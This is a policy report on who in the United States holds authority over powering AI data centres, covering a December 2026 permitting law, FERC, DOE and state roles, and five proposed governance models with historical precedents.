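On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centres from the requirement to pay for grid upgrades if they mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. Lawyers at Earthjustice, an environmental law group, think the wording might also cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT that answer users' requests, though they call the effect uncertain (Johnson 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). If they are right, a data centre that trains AI models would pay the new rates, while an identical one that runs finished models might not, even though one building can do both in the same week.

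Senators had written the text as a final technical amendment to the main bill. The House planned to vote on it around 8 December under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

### What states may demand

States already had versions of many of the tools that Congress listed for them, because they regulated retail service. But a company could have challenged a state's conditions as interference with federal transmission rules, especially after the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's contract for a gas plant in 2016. Congress made such challenges harder by recognising the tools in a federal statute.

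Under the law, a state may require a data centre to obtain new generation as a condition of service, or to accept limits on how much power it draws from the grid. It may also charge the data centre more than the cost it adds and use the extra money for rebates. A state could therefore impose something close to Trump's October demand that large data centres make their own electricity, which he had no clear authority to enforce.

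The September draft gave states two other tools. A state could replace first come, first served with an "open season", in which data centres compete for service. If a utility could supply 300 MW and three companies each wanted all of it, the state could choose the one that offered the most to other customers, for example by paying for a larger power plant than it needed. Under a subsection called "Protection of American Industry", a state could also put data centres in their own customer class, with worse rates and lower priority for service than a steel mill. The draft did not clearly limit that subsection to new data centres, so Legal 500 warned that it might apply to existing ones.

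A state could also use a separate class with lower priority to decide which customers lose power first. FERC left that question to the states when it rejected PJM's curtailment plan in October. Congress allowed states to use these tools but did not require them to, so several sets of rules could still apply during a shortage across PJM.

### On-site power and load reports

Section 2108 of the draft would let groups of batteries, fuel cells, generators and other equipment on the customer's side of the meter sell energy, capacity and ancillary services (the short-term adjustments that keep the grid stable) in wholesale markets. FERC and the grid operators would both have to implement the section. FERC had already told grid operators in 2020 to admit groups of small resources to these markets.

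A data centre with a large battery could use the section to earn money by supplying the grid for an hour on a hot evening. In 2026, PJM had to rely on the Energy Secretary's emergency orders to call on backup generators. A market payment would give owners a reason to offer their generators without an order, although air permit limits on diesel engines would still apply.

Section 2114 addresses the lack of a count of data centres' electricity use. Utilities must separately report the power they sell to data centres, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich that Edwards cites, and EIA collects the figures on a form that utilities already complete. The draft defined a data centre as a customer, or a group of customers on one site, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment.

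These reports will give a better measure of the electricity data centres buy than EIA's proposed survey, because utilities meter what they sell and do not have to rely on the companies' answers. But sales figures alone would miss the power a site generates with its own gas plant. Past sales also don't show whether a company has asked three utilities for the same 300 MW.

### Power lines and federal permits

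Congress also extended FERC's power to approve interstate transmission lines, which had been of little use because DOE had no corridor where FERC could apply it. The law strengthens coordination between transmission planning and the connection of new power plants. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026) also lists, among the draft's transmission provisions, mandatory coordination of regional planning and requirements for technologies that get more capacity out of existing lines. King and colleagues projected that under the draft, companies would build lines between regions at nearly three times the average rate of the last decade or more.

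The planned lines that could benefit include PJM's and SPP's new 765-kilovolt lines and the group of MISO lines that would cross Wisconsin. Together they represent more than $35 billion of investment, according to analysts at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain*. The analysts also noted that FERC, grid operators and state regulators still have to settle who pays for new interstate lines, a question that has long slowed construction. The new pricing policy covers data centres' share of transmission costs but not how Missouri and Indiana should divide the rest. FERC can approve a line only after a company proposes it.

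The rest of the law applies to far more than data centres. Agencies will have one or two years to finish reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that requires them to study a project's effects, and will then have to meet deadlines for the permits. Consultations on endangered species will normally take 60 days instead of 90. Some grid upgrades and gas pipeline improvements in existing corridors will need no NEPA review.

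The law also exempts federal loans and loan guarantees from NEPA, according to Earthjustice. A statutory exemption is much harder to challenge in court than the presumption against NEPA reviews in Trump's July 2025 order. The exemption matters for DOE because its loan office is its main tool for getting power plants and lines built.

Previously, a company that filled 1.5 acres of wetlands to build a data centre needed an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which could take up to two years. Section 1204 raises the limit for the faster general permits from half an acre to two acres, according to NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*. The company would still need the county's zoning approval.

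The law helps gas pipelines more. States have sometimes blocked pipelines that FERC had approved by refusing a certificate under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. New York did this to the Constitution Pipeline, which FERC approved in 2014 and which was never built. States must now limit these reviews to water quality and, for interstate projects, finish them within nine months. This reduces state control over the fuel supply of gas-fired data centres, though states keep control over the data centres themselves.

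### Who holds each duty

The table lists the main duties and powers that affect data centres' electricity, with any reported time limits. The entry on market access comes from the September draft.

| Body | Duty or power | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Revise its transmission pricing policy and propose a rule | 3 March 2027 |
| FERC | Issue the final pricing rule | One year after it publishes the proposal |
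| FERC | Consider applications for a wider range of interstate lines | – |
| FERC and grid operators | Open wholesale markets to groups of on-site resources | – |
| Utilities | Keep data centres' added costs out of other customers' bills; obtain guarantees | Guarantees due before construction |
| State commissions | Set data centres' retail rates; use the optional tools | None; the choice is theirs |
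| Utilities and EIA | Report and collect sales to data centres | – |
| Federal agencies | Complete NEPA reviews | One or two years |
| States and tribes | Complete water-quality reviews of interstate projects | Nine months |

None of these duties makes any one body responsible for getting data centres enough power in time. FERC comes closest because it now has a say over transmission prices and the approval of more lines. But it does not have to ensure that anyone builds power plants, and it has no authority over the retail contract. A utility could meet its duty to other customers by refusing to serve a data centre company until it paid, and the project could wait for years without anyone breaking the law.

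The new time limits make it easier to see which agency is late. Under the old system, a developer often waited on several agencies, each of which could blame the complexity of its review. If an agency now takes three years over a review that Congress limited to two, the developer and the agency's overseers in Congress will know whom to question. The law sets no similar deadline for the studies that a utility or grid operator conducts before connecting a large customer, which often take longer than the federal permits.

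### Objections and replies

Environmental groups accepted that the law would make data centres pay more, but many objected to what senators gave up in exchange. NRDC concluded that the bill would make data centres pay for grid upgrades but also make them easier to build and harder to stop. It objected most strongly to section 1110, which limits judges' power to halt a project while an agency corrects its environmental review. According to NRDC, a judge could not suspend construction even if the agency had skipped the review. The group says the administration is considering at least 35 data centres on public land, and that a judge stopped one in Nevada because officials had not followed the process.

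The law also limits the government's ability to revoke permits for projects in operation or under construction, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*. This reduces investors' risk that a new president will cancel a project halfway through. Oceana, an ocean conservation group, called it irresponsible to lock in permits for offshore drilling while weakening environmental protections. Lavelle (2026), in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*, reports that opponents also feared the law would lock in the administration's decisions on federal land. A limit on revoking permits would not have saved the Grain Belt Express's federal backing, because DOE withdrew a loan guarantee offer, not a permit.

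The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, opposed the whole bill because it said Congress had weakened protection of sacred places and historic sites and had not respected tribes' sovereignty. The law narrows the projects and effects that historic-preservation reviews cover, and its limits on water-quality reviews apply to tribes as well as states. The organisation rejected late changes offered by the bill's supporters as inadequate. Senators Maria Cantwell and Alex Padilla, both Democrats from western states, also cited tribal sovereignty as a reason for opposing the bill, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026).

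Supporters replied that the bill would lower electricity bills and emissions by getting more power lines and plants built. Whitehouse accused opponents of telling "ghost stories" and said that Democrats should not deny voters the accountability they had demanded from data centres. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent, conceded that the bill was not perfect but said it was the one Congress could pass now. Environmental groups were divided. The climate group Evergreen Action defended the bill in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). The trade associations for both clean power and oil also supported it.

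People disagree about the law's effect on emissions largely because they expect companies to build different things with the faster permits. King and colleagues found that the draft would lower national greenhouse-gas emissions in 2040 by 5 to 148 million tonnes, even though it would raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8–15%. The range is wide because the growth of wind and solar power is uncertain, with 17 to 249 GW of additional clean capacity by 2040. Critics such as the Environmental Integrity Project expect pollution from new gas plants and pipelines to outweigh the benefits. NRDC argues that for at least the next two years the administration will keep blocking clean energy while approving pipelines. King and colleagues and the critics could both be right for different periods, since a pipeline can open years before a long power line does.

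### The Democrats' plans for 2027

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and many candidates had promised to restrain data centres. Critics asked why the party should accept a compromise weeks before it gained more power. Jen Duggan, director of the Environmental Integrity Project, complained that the outgoing Congress was rushing the bill through without public hearings, according to HeadTopics' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*.

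Several Democrats in both chambers, including Merkley and Wyden, want the new majority to pass legislation that promotes wind and solar power and limits oil and gas expansion. They have not proposed a new division of authority over data centres' electricity. Their proposed ban on data centres on public land would affect the Interior Department's leasing but not the private sites where companies build most data centres. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any new bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. By then, FERC's final pricing rule should have been in force for most of a year.

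## Proposals for a clear owner

In the permitting law of December 2026, Congress gave new duties to FERC, utilities and the states without putting any of them in charge of powering AI. Think tanks, members of Congress and an AI company have proposed changes that would come closer to putting one person or body in charge, while others want the states to keep the lead. The proposals fit five models: a lead in the White House, the Department of Energy (DOE) as lead department, a FERC with wider powers, a coordinator or authority created by statute, and states and markets under federal minimum rules. The federal government has tried something like most of them before, often in wartime.

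### A White House lead

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the country to build faster, proposed that the president appoint an "AI data center czar". The czar would oversee a search for suitable federal land, simplify permits and work with companies on security. IFP described the czar as the "primary liaison" between the Defense, Energy and Interior departments and NIST, the federal standards institute.

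The czar would also set up "special compute zones", where companies building computing clusters of at least 5 GW would get faster permits and government help with financing. In return, the companies would have to protect their AI models from theft by foreign governments. The zones might be on federal land, near existing nuclear plants or on the sites of retiring coal plants.

The president could appoint a czar without asking Congress, but the czar could not make the agencies' decisions, just as earlier White House coordinators could not. Congress would have to amend many statutes to give a White House official real authority over agencies, and the official would still have no authority over state commissions.

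The strongest tool in IFP's plan is the president's power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require manufacturers to fill orders he considers essential to national defence before any others. IFP wanted him to use it for the gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centres need, because the largest turbine maker was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Prioritising these orders would not increase the supply of turbines, so other buyers would have to wait longer, and some of them may be utilities that serve households. IFP would also use the act's lending powers to expand production, which would take longer.

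President Franklin Roosevelt tried to run electricity policy from the White House before the Second World War. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how he set up a National Defense Power Committee in September 1938 to deal with the shortages his officials expected in a war. The War Department wanted new coal-fired plants in each industrial centre, while the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, wanted both new plants and high-capacity lines between regions. After much infighting, Roosevelt decided that the committee could not work and turned to the commission, which he thought had the technical skill to act decisively.

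Law professors Klass and Owen use this history to argue against presidential control of the grid. In both world wars, they write, presidents relied mainly on agencies that Congress had authorised and staffed with experts. Supporters of a czar can answer that Roosevelt's committee failed because its members could not agree, a problem that one person with the president's backing could avoid. But a czar's influence would last only as long as the president's interest, so a company planning a power plant that will run for 40 years could not rely on the czar's promises. President Trump's AI adviser, Jay Clayton, has no task related to energy.

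### The Energy Department as lead

DOE already has land, laboratories and a very large loan office, and in 2025 it tried to set FERC's agenda on large grid connections. The AI company Anthropic, which would benefit from faster access to power, proposed that the department do more. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that AI will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity in the United States by 2028. It expects that training a single leading model will require a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028.

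Anthropic proposed dividing the work among several departments, including Defense and Interior, which would offer land. DOE would have the most ambitious task, getting power lines built without state approval. Under section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, DOE can join a private developer in building a line in states where either of two federal power agencies operates. A state cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress allows it. Because the 2005 act does not allow it, DOE concluded in 2016 that these lines do not need state consent. Anthropic argued that a section of the 2021 infrastructure law gives DOE similar powers.

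DOE could therefore, in principle, join a utility in building a line that a state had refused, such as the eastern half of Evergy's line in Kansas. Anthropic had shorter lines in mind, of several dozen miles within one state, and wanted DOE to make the developers pay for them. It said the administration could do all this under existing law.

The department also tried section 1222 on a much longer line, the Plains & Eastern Clean Line, which would have run about 700 miles from Oklahoma to Tennessee. In 2011 Arkansas regulators refused to recognise its developer as a public utility. In March 2016 DOE agreed to take part, which would have let the project proceed without the state's approval. Arkansas's members of Congress objected, and even with DOE's participation, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the expected main customer, never agreed to buy the power. DOE and the developer ended their partnership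 two years later without building the line.

The Interior Department led the power industry more directly during the Korean War. The president put it in charge of electric power under the new Defense Production Act, according to Time's *Blueprint for Mobilization*. In December 1950 the department set up an agency that it soon renamed the Defense Electric Power Administration. The agency mobilised utilities for defence production and allocated scarce materials to them, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Defense Electric Power Administration*. One of its branches worked to speed up construction, and another scheduled the delivery of major equipment. Utilities still decided which plants to build, but they needed the agency's help to get enough steel and copper. From 1952 the agency also ran a programme to save electricity in the Northwest.

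The agency relied on delegated authority. President Harry Truman's order *Establishing the Defense Production Administration* (Truman Library) ended the direct grant of authority to Interior and placed a central administrator over industrial production, who then delegated the work on electricity back to the department. Interior abolished the agency in June 1953, two and a half years after creating it. Utilities expanded quickly in those years, but growing household demand gave them reason to do so anyway, so it is hard to say how much the agency achieved.

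The agency is a better model for handling today's shortage of turbines and transformers than for the rest of the problem. It could decide which utility received copper first, but it did not route power lines over a state's objection or decide how much factories and households should each pay. For DOE to set routes and rates nationwide, Congress would have to take authority over siting, and probably some control of retail rates, away from the states.

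The strongest argument against giving DOE that authority is how it has used its emergency power. According to Klass and Owen, the order that kept Michigan's Campbell coal plant open was the first DOE had issued under section 202(c) without a request from a utility, state or grid operator. The owner had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to replace the plant's output. A lead department would have many more opportunities to overrule people who know a local system better than it does.

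Supporters of a DOE lead can reply that the courts ruled against the first Campbell order, and that a statute could set clearer limits than the word "emergency" does. A Secretary is also easier for Congress to question than a czar, because the Senate confirms the Secretary and committees control the department's budget.

### Wider powers for FERC

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants Congress to strengthen FERC so that it can restrain data centres. Its *Mobilize Authority Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* proposes compulsory programmes to make data centres adjust their electricity use, with forced cuts when power is short. It also proposes banning non-disclosure agreements in the proceedings of utilities and grid operators, and having FERC review the extra profit it allows on some transmission lines. AI Now thinks this profit gives utilities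 a reason to build for demand that may never arrive.

AI Now also proposes that FERC keep a national database of proposed data centres, working with state commissions and grid operators. It credits the idea to Matthew McHale and Hannah Wiseman, who wrote a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in January 2026. The database could catch duplicate requests that a company files in different regions, which PJM's registry cannot do. FERC might be able to start it without a new law, because the Federal Power Act lets it investigate electricity sales for Congress even where it cannot regulate them.

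Forcing customers to cut their electricity use would require a new law, because federal authority over retail customers is limited. That limit defeated PJM's curtailment plan, and it would also stop FERC from imposing cuts itself.

Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would move that limit for retail rates. His No Harm Data Centers Act would require certain utilities to charge data centres with peak demand above 50 MW for the power and infrastructure that serve them. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that the text gives FERC "sole authority to approve rates and charges" for those sales, with fines of up to $10 million a day. Landsman described a smaller federal role, in which states would go on regulating while FERC enforced national standards. The bill leaves out cooperatives, city- and state-owned utilities and the Tennessee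 Valley Authority. Landsman plans to combine it with proposals on water, land and secrecy agreements after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

If FERC set data centres' rates and states set everyone else's, two regulators would divide the cost of the same equipment. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion gas plant that serves a data centre and other customers. FERC decides that the data centre should pay 30% of the cost, but the state commission thinks it should pay 40% and lets the utility collect only 60% from other customers. The utility cannot recover the remaining $100 million. If FERC chose 40% and the state 30%, the utility would collect $100 million too much. Congress could avoid this by deciding which regulator's division prevails, but then either FERC would indirectly set household bills or it would have little real authority over data centres' rates.

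State regulators would also object that they hear from local customers and FERC does not. Supporters can answer that PJM's shortage crosses state lines, so no single state commission can deal with it. They can also point out that FERC's predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, used section 202(c) 22 times during the Second World War, according to Klass and Owen. On one day in June 1941 it issued ten orders for the Southeast, where defence factories were using more power than local utilities could supply. Some orders required utilities to connect with their neighbours, and others required new high-voltage circuits to particular sites, including one owned by an aluminium company.

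These orders had the backing of a national defence programme and dealt only with physical connections between utilities, whereas AI Now and Landsman want FERC to decide how retail customers are served and what they pay. The commission also relied on existing power plants, since better connections let one region use another's surplus. Today the PJM region as a whole is short of power, and neither proposal would let FERC order a company to build a plant.

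Analysts at the bank ING think broad federal legislation to restrain data centres is unlikely while Trump is president, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. They also pointed to disagreement over how to divide authority between the states and Washington.

### A coordinator or authority created by statute

Congress could create a new body instead of choosing among existing ones. The boldest version dates from August 1918, when the War Industries Board asked for a law letting the president take central control of existing electric infrastructure and develop new power plants. According to *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026), the board had started as an advisory body and found it needed more authority. Congress had not passed the bill when the war ended three months later.

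Current proposals are much more modest. FAS wants Congress to require the agencies in its plan for measuring AI's energy use to form a working group. The group would meet regularly, settle overlaps between the agencies and publish its progress. It could make agencies' figures on AI consistent, but FAS does not propose that it approve power plants or lines. With two lead agencies and the White House science office as coordinator, it might be unclear who would be responsible if the figures were late.

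In 2004 Congress tried a stronger form of coordination when it created a federal coordinator to help companies build a natural gas pipeline from Alaska to the rest of North America. The coordinator headed an independent office, needed the Senate's approval and would serve until one year after the project was finished, according to the U.S. Code's *Federal Coordinator* (2021). The coordinator could not issue permits for other agencies, but could stop them from adding conditions that the law did not require and that would significantly delay the pipeline. The office could not override FERC's rules for the pipeline.

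The companies never built the line because new supplies of shale gas had made it unattractive, and by 2014 they preferred a project to export liquefied gas to Asia. The coordinator's mandate under the 2004 law covered only a pipeline towards the Canadian border, so it did not cover the export project. The developer asked FERC in August 2014 to end its early review of the pipeline, and FERC told Congress that its staff had stopped work. Congress then left the coordinator's office out of the budget. *Gas pipeline coordinator office in Alaska to close* (Bohrer, 2014) reported that the coordinator, Larry Persily, planned to shut it by the end of February 2015. A few weeks before the closure, Persily told state legislators that FERC was already leading the federal review of the export project (Persily, 2015, *Office of the Federal Coordinator for Alaska Natural Gas Transportation Projects*).

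An earlier Alaska office had even more power. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter moved enforcement of federal permits for a previous version of the pipeline from several agencies to one Federal Inspector. Companies built some southern sections of that system, but not the Alaska section. Congress abolished the office in 1992 and gave its functions to the Energy Secretary, and they later passed to the coordinator, according to the U.S. Code. Both offices failed because the gas was too expensive to deliver, which neither could change, and not because agencies refused to cooperate.

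Data centres differ from the Alaska pipeline because many companies are already asking for power and can pay for it, so faster federal decisions may matter more. But if investment in AI fell, a permanent power authority might be left defending projects that nobody wanted. The Alaska case also suggests that Congress should describe an authority's task broadly. A law written for the large training clusters of 2026 might not cover what companies want to build in 2032.

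The Permitting Council has lasted longer because it is not tied to one project. Congress set it up as a temporary body and made it permanent in 2021. An agency that falls behind a project's published timetable must explain the delay. If agencies cannot agree on the dates, the White House budget director can settle the dispute, which gives the council more power than most coordinators have.

The council's record is mixed. One project on its list, the Vineyard Wind offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, was expected to receive a federal decision in August 2019. The Interior Department postponed the decision to study the effects of other planned wind farms and did not approve the project until May 2021, after a new president had taken office. The delay was visible on the public timetable, but this did not make Interior act. Interior took about two years to review a new route for another listed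 project, the SunZia power line from New Mexico to Arizona, and finished in 2023. How much credit the council deserves is hard to know, since developers who apply for its help may be better prepared than others.

A new authority could avoid the council's weakness if Congress let it issue one permit in place of several. The usual objection is that creating it would take years. The president would have to nominate a head, the Senate would have to confirm them, and the staff would have to learn work that other agencies already do. Companies that want power in three years might not get it any sooner. Supporters can reply that the shortage will last into the 2030s and that a statute gives an office more stability than an executive order. But the Alaska coordinator's fixed term did not protect that office once Congress stopped funding it, so an authority would also need its own income, such as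 the fees that fund most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work.

### States and markets under federal minimum rules

Many proposals would leave retail rates and siting to the states but set a minimum standard in federal law. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the mildest, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed 417–3 in September 2026. It would use a 1978 law on retail rates to give each state one year to start considering the bill's standard for loads of 100 MW or more, and two years to accept or reject it, as POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* explains. States that had already considered a similar rule would be exempt.

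The law that Trump signed in December goes further because its rule on added costs is binding. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed additional national rules in four bills that he calls a National Data Center Plan. The bills would require data centres to pay for their own energy and measure their water and electricity use. They would also require a pre-construction assessment of a site's cumulative effects on communities, the environment and national security, according to News India Times' *Virginia Congressman Suhas Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (2026).

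AI Now belongs partly in this group, even though it wants a stronger FERC. It asks Congress to leave permits and land use to state and local governments and to state that federal rules do not prevent stricter local ones. In its view, data centres that draw on local water or power lines should need local approval even on federal land. IFP and Anthropic, by contrast, saw federal land partly as a way around state and local obstacles.

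The main difficulty with state leadership is that electricity and companies both cross state lines. According to AI Now Institute, when a data-centre project met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, the developer moved it just across the border to Mississippi, where its pollution could still reach the same people. In PJM's region, a state that accepts many data centres can raise capacity prices in the other states. A federal minimum on connection costs does not deal with either problem.

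Supporters of state leadership can answer that the states have often moved first. Texas adopted its rules on disconnections before NERC had a standard, and several states created rates for large customers before Congress acted. If one state makes a mistake, the others can avoid it, whereas a national mistake affects everyone. Utilities have also cooperated across state borders without a single body in charge. Days after the United States entered the Second World War, 11 utilities in the Southwest agreed to share power because a planned aluminium plant in Arkansas needed 120 MW and the state had only 100 MW of capacity. They expected new lines between their systems to free another 200 MW from existing plants, according to Emanuel and colleagues. Their agreement became the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), now one of the six grid operators that answered FERC in November 2026.

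That example shows that voluntary cooperation can go far when the region has spare power and everyone accepts the purpose. War production gave the utilities a reason to cooperate that a company's data centre does not. Today a utility in a state with spare capacity may prefer to keep it for its own future customers, and its regulators may require it to.

### How the models score

The table applies the five tests of an owner to each model as its supporters propose it. The statutory authority has no detailed current draft, so the table uses an assumed version in which Congress lets one office issue all the federal permits for a project but leaves siting and retail rates to the states.

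| Model | Mandate for the whole problem | Power to decide | Information | Money | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House lead | Partly: building AI sites, with little on household bills | Weak: can press departments but not states | Partly: what agencies know | Partly: can steer other agencies' loans | Clear, but only to the president |
| DOE as lead | Partly: supply and finance | Partly: its own land, its loans and some power lines | Partly: national statistics, but few companies' plans | Strong: over $250 billion in loan authority | Clear for its own decisions, to Congress and the president |
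| Wider FERC powers | Partly: costs and reliability | Strong on rates and curtailment; none on building plants | Strong, if it keeps a national register | Partly: decides who pays but does not invest | Shared among five commissioners |
| Statutory authority | Strong, if Congress writes it broadly | Partly: federal permits only | Depends on the law | Depends on fees or yearly budgets | Clear: one confirmed head |
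| States and markets | None: each state looks after its own customers | Strong within a state | Partly: applications to local utilities | Strong: states set retail rates | Clear within a state, weak across a region |

No model passes all five tests as proposed. DOE and the states do best on money, for example, but DOE cannot set the retail rate that repays a new line, and a state cannot lend $5 billion to build one. A larger budget would not settle a disagreement between them over the line's route.

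The White House, DOE and a new authority all score below the states on power to decide, the second column, because the states control the siting of plants and lines and the terms of retail service. Those two decisions have stopped or delayed the most projects in this field. Any of the three bodies could become an owner if Congress moved both decisions to the federal government, but otherwise each would remain a coordinator with varying amounts of money. Landsman's bill would give FERC one of the two decisions.

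The models can also be combined. Congress could have FERC keep the register, let DOE finance the projects that the register shows to be real, and leave retail rates to the states, subject to the federal minimum. This would give all three better data and make better use of loans without a fight over state authority, and it might be the easiest package to pass. But it would again divide responsibility among them.

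### Bills, the environment and limits on growth

Many people who distrust data centres do not want any federal body put in charge of powering AI. They expect that such a body would measure its success in gigawatts and treat concerns about household bills, pollution and AI itself as obstacles.

IFP's plan gives some reason for concern about a czar. To speed up construction, it suggested that the Defense Secretary exempt projects from endangered species rules on national security grounds. It also suggested using the rules for classified projects to keep environmental reviews from the public, and noted that this would make it harder for opponents to sue. Following this advice would be part of the czar's job as IFP described it. Anthropic's plan would help protect other customers by charging developers for power lines, but it too treats state and local zoning mainly as a cause of delay.

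One reply is to write the other duties into the owner's mandate. This report's test of a mandate already requires a reliable supply and fair bills for other customers, so a body that ignored them would fail it. IFP's proposal to give companies faster permits if they secure their models shows how such conditions could work. Congress could bar the owner from approving a project until the state commission certifies that other customers would not pay for it. It could also require the owner to consider pollution near the site.

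An owner with several duties would have to weigh them against each other, and courts usually leave such judgments to the agency if it explains them. Congress faced this problem in 1974, when it took reactor safety away from the agency that promoted nuclear power. Doing the same here would leave environmental permits and retail rates to separate bodies that have no duty to build. But the owner could not guarantee approvals from those bodies, so the more independent they are, the less fair it would be to blame the owner for a late project.

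Limits on AI growth are even harder to fit into the models. An owner with a duty to meet demand would have no basis for refusing a company that could pay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. AI Now supports a temporary national moratorium, and more than 200 environmental groups have called for one. Trump, who would appoint the head of most of these bodies, has argued that China would take any data centres that the United States did not want.

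A body that decides which data centres get electricity could also refuse some of them, and AI Now wants its register partly to prevent companies from building too much. A president who favoured limits could use a strong owner to slow the industry more effectively than dozens of separate states could. Some supporters of faster building may therefore prefer divided authority, under which a company refused by New York could still build in Ohio. A law creating an owner would have to state whether the owner must supply all the power that AI companies request or decide how much they should have.
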